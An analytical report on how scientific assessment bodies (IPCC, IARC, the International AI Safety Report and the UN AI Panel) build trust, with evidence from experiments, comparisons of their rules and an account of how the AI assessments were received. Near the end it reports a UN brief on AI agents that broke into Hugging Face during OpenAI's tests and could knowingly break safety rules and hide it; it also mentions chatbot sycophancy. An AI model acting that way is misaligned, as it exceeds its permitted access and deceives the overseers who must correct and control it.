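People thought the scientists in the majority were more skilled, but also more biased, when agreement was higher. Both conclusions are reasonable, since either clear evidence or a shared prejudice can produce agreement. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect on belief. This share was 40% and 9% in two further experiments with different samples and methods, so its size is very uncertain.

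About a quarter of participants went against the average trend and became less convinced as agreement increased. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% became less convinced, though the difference is so small that random variation in people's answers could explain much of this. Either way, near-unanimity seems to have no great advantage over a very large majority.

This is mildly encouraging for a panel that reports dissent. If a panel reported that 90% of its members supported a finding, rather than 99%, readers' belief would fall by an average of about two points out of 100. The experiment cannot show whether readers would give the panel credit for honesty, because the percentages came from an imaginary survey of scientists, not from a body that chose to publish its disagreements. Participants also learned only how many scientists dissented, whereas a real dissenter can appear on television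 and explain why they think the majority is wrong.

The AI assessments can state a consensus only where one exists. If they claimed unanimity on the pace of progress, critics could quote the contributors against their own report.

Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether two short texts would improve people's opinion of climate scientists. One, which described the long history and foundations of climate science, raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points out of 100. The other described how scientific institutions restrain bias, which is roughly what an assessment body does when it publicises its own rules. It may have made the scientists seem slightly more skilled, by 1.9 points, but it had little effect on how biased they seemed, and its effect on belief was too small to distinguish from zero.

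In both food research and climate science, telling people about safeguards did little to remove a suspicion of bias. Information about what scientists know, and how long they have known it, had a slightly clearer effect. AI panels would find it harder to provide such information, because the study of advanced AI risks has no comparably long record.

### Fair procedures and wider participation

Besley and colleagues based their experiments on research into procedural fairness, much of it about workplaces, courts and politics. People in those studies were more willing to accept a decision that went against them if they thought that the decision-makers had followed a fair process. Having a say mattered to them even when they did not get what they wanted. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed that people look for six things when they judge a process:

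- The decision-makers suppress their own bias.
- They give accurate information to those affected.
- They apply the same rules to everyone, and keep to them over time.
- They hear those affected.
- They allow decisions to be corrected.
- They act ethically.

According to this research, fairness matters most when people cannot tell what the right answer is, and most readers of an AI assessment are in that position. It matters least to people with a strong moral conviction. Someone who believes that building advanced AI is wrong, or that restricting research is wrong, is unlikely to change their mind because a panel consulted widely.

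There is less evidence from real scientific committees. Besley and colleagues cite *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005), a survey of people who attended meetings of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Those who thought the procedures were fair were more satisfied and more willing to accept the outcome. The survey cannot show which came first, because people who like a decision may be more inclined to call the process fair. People who attend such meetings also know far more about them than the general public does.

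The food experiments give some idea of how people respond when a project includes another kind of participant. In 2017, including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised perceived fairness by 0.41 points for research on trans fats and by 0.27 for research on grains. Including Purdue University had no clear effect. But in the later experiments, adding the Union of Concerned Scientists to a partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's had hardly any benefit. Including a critical organization may reassure people in general but do little to offset a company's presence.

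These results are weak evidence about the UN AI Panel, where arguments about participation mostly concern countries and regions. Including more experts from developing countries answers a complaint about who has a right to speak, and an American's opinion of a food study cannot show how a Kenyan minister would respond. Some research on fairness also finds that fair treatment has more influence within a group than between groups. If that holds for nations, a fair procedure may have the least influence on readers who see the panel as belonging to a foreign power.

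### Uncertainty and corrected mistakes

None of these experiments varied how uncertain the scientists said they were, or whether they admitted an error. Leventhal's list includes accurate information and decisions that can be corrected, which is a reason to expect both kinds of openness to help a body's legitimacy. Their effect on credibility is harder to predict, because readers might see an admission as a sign of honesty or incompetence.

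Stating uncertainty is also different from reporting dissent. Forty experts may all agree that the evidence is too weak to say how likely a disaster is. This consensus gives a minister much less to act on than a consensus that the danger is real. The results on agreement among climate scientists are a poor guide to how people would respond to a consensus about uncertainty, because those scientists were asked a yes-or-no question.

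The speed and source of a correction probably affect trust. The climate panel's slow response to its glacier error gave critics a second complaint, but one case cannot show how much trust a prompt correction would have preserved. Researchers could tell participants about a mistake in a report and vary whether its authors or an opponent announced it. This matters in practice for an AI panel because readers may not distinguish an updated finding from a wrong one.

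### The evidence for each feature

Confidence in the last column means confidence that the result would hold for an international panel on AI.

| Feature | Best evidence | Direction and size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company takes part | Besley and colleagues, 2017; 1,153 people in two experiments | Lowers perceived fairness by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 7-point scale | High for the direction, low for the size |
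| Safeguards against bias | Besley and colleagues, 2019; 2,339 people in two experiments | One safeguard raises perceived fairness by 0.2 to 0.7 points; more add little | Moderate |
| Disclosure alone | Medical experiments summarised by Besley and colleagues, 2017 | Lowers trust compared with silence; protection against later exposure not measured | Moderate for the loss, very low for the protection |
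| Members recommend policies | Kotcher and colleagues; Beall and colleagues | Usually little or no loss; depends on the proposal | Moderate |
| Members show party allegiance | Alabrese and colleagues; about 3,700 people | Lowers credibility by 7% to 39%, mostly among opponents | High in the United States, low elsewhere |
| Experts agree | Orchinik and colleagues; 847 people in the main comparison | Raises belief by 0.24 points out of 100 for each point of agreement; about a quarter of people react the other way | Moderate |
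| Wider participation | Besley and colleagues, 2017 | Adding a non-profit group raises perceived fairness by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but not reliably when a company takes part | Low |
| Stated uncertainty and corrections | Theory of procedural fairness | Probably helps legitimacy; effect on credibility unclear | Very low |

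## The rules of the assessment bodies compared

A safeguard can win back trust only if a body has adopted it and outsiders can find out about it. The IPCC, IARC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel have made different choices about nearly every step of an assessment, from picking experts to correcting mistakes.

The UN AI Panel's rules are the least complete. The UN General Assembly's four-page founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, covers the panel's mandate, selection and funding but leaves most of the working procedure to its members. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, noted in *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that the June 2025 draft had less detail than earlier ones. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains in his Council on Foreign Relations article that governments settled for a vague resolution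 because they could not agree on fuller principles.

An asterisk in the table marks a point on which the UN has given no further detail in the resolution, its published answers to common questions or the panel's preliminary report.

| | IPCC | IARC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Elected scientific leaders choose from nominees of governments and other organisations | IARC staff | UK government commissioned the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes 40 people; General Assembly appoints them |
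| Control of the text | Authors write; governments approve the summary line by line | Working group | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Declarations before the meeting; some people with ties may advise but not evaluate | Contributors' affiliations published | Members must disclose interests to the UN; no rule on managing them* |
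| Review of drafts | Outside experts and governments; Review Editors check the replies | Working group; observers see the drafts | Advisory panel and outside reviewers | Members; outside consultation is optional* |
| Dissent | Chapters describe competing views | Text can describe other interpretations, without names | Text describes disagreements among experts | General notice that members need not endorse every point* |
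| Errors | Published protocol | A later group can reassess a substance | Next edition can revise findings | Promise of revision, but no procedure* |
| Money | Mostly voluntary payments by governments | Member countries and research grants | UK government support | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts not given* |
| Secretariat | Staff at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva | IARC staff in Lyon | UK AI Security Institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it |
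| Time | Six to seven years | Eight-day meeting after months of preparation | About a year | One year; under four months for the preliminary report |

The judgements below about which attacks the rules will attract are inferences, because the attacks cannot be predicted from the text of the rules alone. Earlier disputes over climate, cancer and other subjects are the best available test of these inferences.

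### The last word on the text

Governments have the most influence over the text at the IPCC, where they help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary. Approval should protect a report from attack by the countries that took part, because a government that has approved a sentence can hardly complain later that it wasn't consulted. The dispute over chapter 8 is consistent with this, since no member country supported Seitz, though they may simply have thought he was wrong.

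Approval makes it easy to claim that diplomats diluted the science. It can also make ordinary editing look like tampering, because critics can compare the published text with the version governments saw. Critics accused Santer of tampering even though governments had only accepted his chapter, without going through it line by line. Approval also does not secure a government's lasting support. American delegates helped approve IPCC summaries, but the United States still worked to replace Robert Watson.

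IARC leaves each classification to a group of experts that disbands after its meeting. No government can change the classification, and critics cannot campaign to remove the group once it has disbanded. During the glyphosate dispute, critics instead targeted IARC's director, its American funding and individual experts.

The International AI Safety Report depends much more on one person. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio as chair, and government nominees advise him. Because the nominees cannot insist on changes, the writers can work quickly, and critics will struggle to argue that diplomats wrote the findings. But relying on one chair gives opponents an obvious target, and Watson's removal suggests they may attack a chair even if they find no fault in any report. Governments could not vote Bengio out as they did Watson,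 but critics could call the report a British project because one government commissioned it.

The British government published the report's rules in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. They require an open and publicly known process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The exception is sensible for a report that discusses biological weapons, but it lets a suspicious reader imagine that any gap in the argument hides secret evidence.

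The members of the UN AI Panel decide on its findings, and the United Nations states in its *FAQ* that nobody at the UN reviews or approves them. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules make it hard to claim that diplomats edited the report. They also give governments less of a stake in it than they have in an IPCC summary, so a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

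Governments can still influence what the panel studies. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. At the first briefing, on 19 June 2026, the European Union suggested topics for the panel's thematic briefs, including the environment and the impact of AI on children, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). In the preliminary report, published twelve days later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed the environment and child safety among possible briefs and offered to take on new tasks from member states. These are obvious topics, and the panel may well have chosen them without prompting. Suggesting a topic is also much less intrusive than editing a conclusion, but a critic could cite the suggestions to allege political influence.

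### Choosing the experts

The Secretary-General found the UN panel's members through an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place. The General Assembly had asked for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. It allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excluded UN employees. The members had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

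These limits protect the panel from the charge that one country or company dominates it. They do less to answer the American complaint that the selection was not transparent. The UN has published the criteria, but its *FAQ* does not explain how reviewers weighed expertise against regional balance, or how much "due consideration" they gave to government nominees. So a disappointed applicant or government cannot check why someone else got the place.

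The General Assembly could have given governments more control, as the IPCC does, but the rejection of Watson shows the danger of political interference. Letting the panel choose its own members would reduce that danger but make the panel look more like a closed group.

### Which UN office runs the secretariat

Commentators give different accounts of the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide it, and preferred to draw on several UN bodies that work on AI. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, states that the secretariat sits within that office and that the office has its own policy mandate.

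Oweke describes the secretariat that governments wanted, while Tucker and colleagues describe, in somewhat simplified form, the one that was set up. The General Assembly's resolution named no office and asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI. The *FAQ* and the preliminary report both confirm that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Gill, was then given the job of coordinating the secretariat. The secretariat also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

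According to the staff list in the preliminary report, Gill's office handles coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and nine officials from five other UN bodies serve as rapporteurs. To protect the panel's independence, the drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. The panel describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs.

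This separation is a good answer to the claim that UN officials write the findings. The office's other roles are harder to defend. The Inquirer reported that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO had reviewed the applications for membership. The office that coordinates the secretariat and raises the panel's money therefore also helped choose its experts. None of this is evidence of misconduct, but critics of the panel's procedure could accurately cite it.

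### Ties to companies

An allegation of conflict of interest or bias can harm an assessment even if it is false. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that such allegations may undermine even reports from fully competent panels.

Members of the UN AI Panel must keep their disclosures of interests up to date after appointment. In a case like Christopher Portier's, a member who signed a contract with a law firm soon after a report came out would have to disclose it, but only if they were still on the panel.

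Outsiders see much less about panel members' interests than the UN does. The short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* list people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director of Sberbank, a large Russian bank. Several academics on the panel have also founded companies. The biographies do not cover shares, grants or consulting fees, and Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report contains no declarations by individual members.

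Other bodies disclose interests in various ways. Tucker and colleagues compare three:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

Confidential declarations spare experts public scrutiny of their finances, which may make them easier to recruit. The public must then trust the committee, just as it had to trust WHO's judgement about its influenza advisers in 2009. A searchable database removes the suspicion of secrecy but gives opponents a list of ties to exploit. The glyphosate case suggests that early disclosure is still worthwhile despite this drawback. IARC had announced Portier's job with an advocacy group before the meeting, so critics could not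 claim to have uncovered it, and they concentrated on his later contract.

A body can also exclude industry experts altogether. Under the European Union's (2025) rules for the scientific panel that supports its AI law, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The UN panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta would not meet that standard. Excluding industry experts prevents the simplest criticism of participants, but the body may lose people who know how companies train and test their most advanced systems.

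The case histories suggest that excluding industry changes what critics object to but does not end the dispute. IARC excluded unpublished company studies, and critics accused it of cherry-picking. The pollinator assessment included company scientists, and other scientists objected.

IARC's category of invited specialist, which let Portier advise without a vote, is a useful compromise. An AI panel could ask a company's employee to explain a safety test and leave other members to decide how much the test proves.

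### Reviewing each other's drafts

The UN AI Panel divided its first report among seven working groups, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Bengio told the General Assembly that everybody could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. Its weekly meetings were also open to all members.

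This gave members many chances to correct each other and makes it harder to claim that the two co-chairs wrote the report alone. But the members are all authors of the same document, and the resolution does not require an outside review, though it allows them to consult outside experts informally. The panel called its preliminary report a foundation for wider consultation, and Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult non-members.

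The panel has no formal outside review, which leaves its procedure open to attack. The report's reference list has two entries for the International AI Safety Report under different numbers, and lists one article about flattering chatbots twice in a row. These duplicates do not affect any finding, but they are easy for a hostile reader to spot and suggest that the panel was short of time.

The panel also uses the Safety Report as its source for the "evidence dilemma", so the two bodies' agreement on this point is not independent. A reviewer who worked on neither report could ask whether other research supports the claim.

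Outside review alone is not enough, since the glacier error was published even though reviewers had noticed it. The panel would also need to keep a record of review comments and replies, like the one the InterAcademy Council used to trace that failure.

### Recording dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. Its preliminary report includes a general notice that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this notice how many members objected to a particular finding.

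Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This implies that some members would have supported stronger warnings. Readers cannot tell who they were, or whether other members wanted weaker ones.

The panel does not name dissenters, which makes it harder for opponents to quote one member against the rest but easier for them to allege that the panel suppressed disagreement. The International AI Safety Report avoids some of this problem by describing competing expert views in the text. Critics can still quote those views, but they cannot present them as disagreement that the report concealed.

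The panel is more open about missing evidence. It lists several subjects where the science does not yet support confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, the conditions under which AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and how well existing AI rules work. This list protects the panel from the charge of overconfidence, but it does not show where members drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

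### Correcting errors

The panel has promised to update its findings through thematic briefs and annual reports. It has not said who decides whether a passage is wrong, how quickly it must reply to a complaint or where it will publish a correction. The IPCC's slow response to the glacier error shows the harm in leaving such questions unanswered.

The panel could also label each change as an update or a correction, which would make it harder for critics to present every update as an admission of error.

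The panel's first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, makes this more urgent. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel published the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", in time for a meeting of world leaders. Early release allowed governments to use the findings while the incident was still recent. But if the edited version differs, critics can compare the two, as the Global Climate Coalition did with versions of chapter 8. The panel could prepare for this by publishing a dated list of every change and the reason for it.

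### Money and time

The General Assembly asked for the panel's secretariat support to come from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute more. It wanted these contributions made public. The panel has named its donors but has not given amounts or separated money from in-kind help. At the June briefing, Bengio appealed to governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he called vital for the panel's future work, after the one in Madrid in April.

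Naming the donors answers the charge of hidden funding, but readers also need the amounts to judge how much influence each donor could have. Voluntary funding also lets any large donor apply pressure by threatening to withdraw its money, as members of the US Congress did with IARC. The resolution would even allow an AI company to contribute, and the experiments on food research suggest that accepting such a contribution would reduce public trust.

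The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after it first met on 3 March. In that time it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. A short schedule makes the findings more relevant, but critics can call them hasty. The IPCC has a long cycle, so critics can make the opposite complaint, that its evidence is out of date. That problem would be much more serious for AI than for most climate questions.

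IARC's experts could produce a defensible judgement in a short meeting because they had prepared drafts in advance and had a narrow question to answer. The UN AI Panel, by contrast, covered seven broad fields in less than four months. Its thematic briefs are closer to IARC's model because each can address one subject. They may be easier to defend than the annual report if the panel gives outsiders time to check them.

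### An expert committee with a council of governments

Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published a more elaborate plan, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, through the University of Oxford. To combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy, they proposed an advisory council of 40 member states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. Four working groups would cover subjects such as AI's capabilities, risks and impacts.

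A council would have given governments a recognised place to state their priorities, and experts accused of taking political orders could have pointed to the boundary between the two bodies. The council might also have met some of developing countries' demands for representation.

The main objection to a council is that it gives a hostile government a way to delay the work. Richer countries opposed any such channel for governments during the negotiations, and the General Assembly chose a single body of individual experts. The case histories support both sides, since the Madrid meeting gave Saudi Arabia a chance to object to chapter 8 but also won over Kenya's delegate. A council would probably not have satisfied the United States, which objected to the UN's involvement and not just to the panel's structure.

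### Proposals to change the present panel

Tucker and colleagues accept the panel's basic design and propose changes to its procedures. They think the panel could make some of these changes itself, while others would need action by member states and the UN. One of the colleagues, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Under one proposal, the panel would publish its method, including how it selects priorities, how it decides when members disagree and how much agreement counts as a consensus. A rule written before a dispute would make it harder to accuse the co-chairs of improvising. But with fixed thresholds, members may bargain over wording until enough of them agree, and a finding that just reaches the threshold can look more settled than it is. Reporting the level of support for the most important findings would reduce this problem.

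Tucker and colleagues also ask the panel to present competing views where there is no consensus, and to use standard terms for confidence. The experiment on agreement among climate scientists suggests that admitting modest dissent would reduce belief only slightly. Standard terms need more care, because some IPCC authors misused them. The panel would also need to explain the evidence for each rating.

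Granting their request for records of the panel's deliberations would be riskier. The records would let outsiders check whether members had considered an objection. But experts may speak less freely if their employers or governments can read what they said, and the letters from Monsanto's lawyers to IARC's experts show that this concern is realistic. The panel could publish outside comments and its replies but keep members' remarks in meetings private. Critics would then have the part of the record that was most useful in the glacier case.

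For conflicts of interest, they recommend itemised declarations by every member and a standing committee that can require recusal, which means keeping a member out of decisions that affect their interests. Unlike disclosure, recusal deals with the bias itself, but in a small panel it could remove the few members who understand a subject best. With 40 people spread over seven fields, losing two from one group would matter. A narrow rule would limit the loss by letting a Meta employee, for example, answer questions about Meta's tests but not draft or approve the findings on them.

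Itemised declarations may also discourage good candidates who do not want to publish their finances. The declarations may not increase public trust in the panel much either, since safeguards restored only part of the lost trust in the trans fat experiments. The better argument for recusal is that it could prevent a biased finding.

One proposal is to pool funding so that nobody can connect one government's money to a particular report. However, donors may give less if they have no say over how their money is used, and a pool that depends on three or four donors would still lose much of its money if one left. Pooling would work best with many contributors and a limit on each one's share, but the panel has not yet attracted that many.

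Finally, Tucker and colleagues want the scientific work clearly separated from the secretariat. The drafting staff already answer to the panel on content. To complete the separation, the panel would need to extend this arrangement to the rapporteurs and keep fundraising apart from the scientific work. A completely independent secretariat would cost more, which is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's request to use existing resources.

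Member states will soon have a chance to change the panel's rules. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, and later that year the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Panel members therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments in their first comprehensive report, even though no government can edit it. If they published their rules on recusal, late changes and corrections well before May, critics could hardly claim that the panel had written those rules to protect a particular finding.

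## How the two AI assessments have been received

The UN AI Panel drew criticism before it had finished its rules. The United States objected to the panel before its first meeting, and researchers published a detailed criticism of its independence a week after its first report. The International AI Safety Report has caused less controversy, but in 2026 it lost the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

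### Backing for the International AI Safety Report

The United States supported the report at first. A Commerce Department official was on the advisory panel for the 2024 interim report, and the first full edition, in January 2025, listed the department among its backers. AI then advanced so quickly that the writers issued two updates before the second edition in February 2026.

About 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the European Union, backed the second edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist who asked about the decision.

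American officials may have disliked the findings, or they may have wanted fewer international commitments of any kind. The timing fits the second explanation, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and later in February it voted against the UN AI Panel before the panel had written anything. But officials could also have disliked the findings.

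The American decision not to back the report made little practical difference, because the writers do not need any government's consent. If the report had used line-by-line approval, an American refusal might have blocked its summary. Instead, the report lost one backer. The symbolic loss is larger, since the United States has more direct authority over the leading AI developers than any other country.

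There is some evidence that governments pay attention to the report, but much less that they act on it. At the AI summit in Delhi on 20 February, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo joined Bengio to discuss what had changed since the previous edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio cited AI agents that work for long periods with less human oversight. Adam Beaumont, who heads Britain's AI Security Institute, also took part, but his institute provides the report's secretariat, so his presence was not an independent endorsement.

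United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* also lists the 2025 edition as further reading, along with a paper Bengio co-wrote on the dangers of superintelligent agents. The list shows that UN science advisers knew of the report, but it doesn't show that the report changed their minds or anyone's policy.

### Criticism of its focus, chair and sponsor

The first full edition covered a wide range of harms. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a reposted press summary, begins with the warning that AI's impact on jobs will "likely be profound". The narrower 2026 edition left some of these harms to the UN, but critics have since accused the UN AI Panel of neglecting everyday harms too.

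Computer scientists disagree about Bengio's own views. He and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has called such concerns "complete B.S." LeCun was disputing that opinion, not the report. In the report, Bengio and his co-authors claim wide agreement on the core findings and acknowledge that some questions remain divisive. But readers who know Bengio mainly for his warnings may assume that he wrote the report to support them.

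The report's British sponsor faced criticism before the work began. In October 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* presented an investigation by a group called The Citizens into the government team that later became the AI Security Institute. The group had examined the members' backgrounds and claimed that private interests might unduly influence them. The headline also mentioned effective altruism, a charitable movement whose supporters have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. The investigators therefore suspected the team of being close both to business and to people who fear AI, and later critics saw the same combination in the UN AI Panel.

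### The vote on the UN AI Panel

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people for the UN AI Panel, and the General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

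The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She refused to give up authority to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and called instead for cooperation among "like-minded nations".

The panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge that the UN had exceeded its mandate fits it poorly. The charge makes more sense against the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss policy, which Lovelace criticised in the same speech. The panel's reports feed into that meeting, so a government that opposes the Dialogue has some reason to oppose the panel too. Her concern about authoritarian influence is harder to support from the panel's membership. Of the 40 members, two are Chinese, one is Russian, and two are American (Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha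 Palmer, formerly of the University of Colorado).

Ukraine had a narrower complaint. It objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation and ethics, because of his links to a state-owned bank. But it still accepted the panel itself, which Cyprus welcomed on behalf of the European Union and other countries, including Ukraine.

The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. Cyprus called scientific excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy", while Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, stressed those countries' fair inclusion in decisions about AI. The vote shows that most governments accepted that the panel should exist, but not whether they would believe its findings, because it had not yet produced any.

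### How the UN presented the July report

Guterres introduced the preliminary report to journalists on 1 July. He drew his own lesson for governments, "do not wait", and then left before the questions out of respect for the panel's independence. The quotation comes from an automatic United Nations transcript.

Another UN official claimed more for the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI than the panel had. In an announcement of the report, Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, said that AI could displace workers and widen inequality, and called these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had reviewed other people's research without verifying it, and had listed AI's effect on jobs among the subjects on which science does not yet support confident conclusions. A critic could quote Gill to accuse the panel of exaggeration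 even though its members had been careful.

Several reporters thought the panel was too timid. One from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. An AFP reporter pointed out that the IPCC had spent years explaining climate science without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and that truth gets distorted when people mix it with their preferences. Maria Ressa, his co-chair, added that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

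Ressa also told the reporters that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May. These candid details help readers judge the report, but anyone who wants to call the work rushed can also cite them.

### Doubts about the panel's independence and evidence

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked for declarations of interest and clearer procedures, and made several complaints about the report's content.

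Critics have noticed that the panel warns against relying on safety tests by the companies that build AI, yet bases many of its own claims on material from those companies or people close to them. Examples include benchmark scores and estimates of how fast AI agents are improving. The panel may have had no better evidence, but in that case it should explain how it accounted for where the evidence came from.

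*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the panel's box on dangerous cyber capabilities drew its claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model, from three documents. Anthropic wrote two of them, and the third came from Mozilla, a participant in the Anthropic project under discussion. The blogger had complained about these sources in April and was annoyed that the panel had not cited him, but anyone can check the references. The choice of sources does not prove that the claims are false, but it resembles the IPCC's reliance on the WWF report about glaciers.

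Tucker and colleagues also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risks get more space than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They observe that these priorities match the research interests of some of the best-known members, although they say they do not doubt anyone's integrity. The match is weak evidence of bias, since people who think a subject is important tend to study it and to give it more space in a report. But the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, so outsiders cannot rule out bias.

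Another objection is that the panel focuses on the weaknesses of AI governance and gives too little credit to laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. Tucker and colleagues fear that governments will turn to improvised measures if they think existing law is useless. Their example is an American order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order illustrates the danger, but the panel's report came out later and so cannot have caused it.

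Other critics thought the UN was too close to the companies. On the day the report came out, Common Dreams drew attention to a separate AI commission that the UN and its telecommunication agency, ITU, were setting up. The head of Salesforce was to co-chair it, and its members included the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission has no role in the panel's findings, but ITU provides staff for the panel's secretariat, and many readers will not distinguish between the UN's AI bodies.

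Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* praises the panel for recognising that countries that depend on foreign AI may lose practical control over it. But it criticises a UN-run Global AI Fund, which it describes as the panel's proposed response, though the panel may have meant only to list the fund as an option.

### Salvaggio's criticism of the definition of AI

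Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, compares this definition with earlier official ones to show that references to the people who build AI have gradually disappeared.

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored "designed to operate" in its 2024 law, but the UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

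Salvaggio argues that such language hides responsibility. The panel writes, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. He replies that companies strengthened the habit by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then chose to release the chatbots. He wants the panel to name the companies, much as the IPCC attributes global warming to human activity.

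He is right about the wording, and the panel could adopt his version of the sycophancy example without changing any finding. His explanation for the wording is less convincing. He attributes the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but the OECD had removed "human-defined" well before the panel existed. He also quotes a passage from the same report that names "design and deployment decisions" as the main causes of harm. The panel seems to have been inconsistent, and forty people writing quickly is a better explanation for that than the chair's philosophy.

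Naming the developers would not settle the scientific question either. They may be responsible for releasing a system that behaves in a way they neither wanted nor expected, but researchers still need to find out why it behaves that way.

### The September brief

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerned the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. It drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It therefore went beyond OpenAI's own account, as the July critics had good reason to want.

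The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the immediate lesson was a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that the way companies now train agents could give the agents goals nobody assigned and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Stopping the agents this time did not show that people could control more capable ones. The panel did not estimate how likely or how close a severe loss of control was, and warned readers not to be reassured by that uncertainty.

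dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres issued a statement of support on the same day, 21 September, and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. Also that day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated a need for an independent supervisory body. The brief probably had little influence on this declaration, because governments usually agree such texts in advance.

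Journalists often reported the brief as a demand for action. In their headlines, dpa-AFX and Legit.ng (*As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*) reported that the panel had called for stronger safeguards. The Hindustan Times reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI. The brief contains a review of methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but no recommendations.

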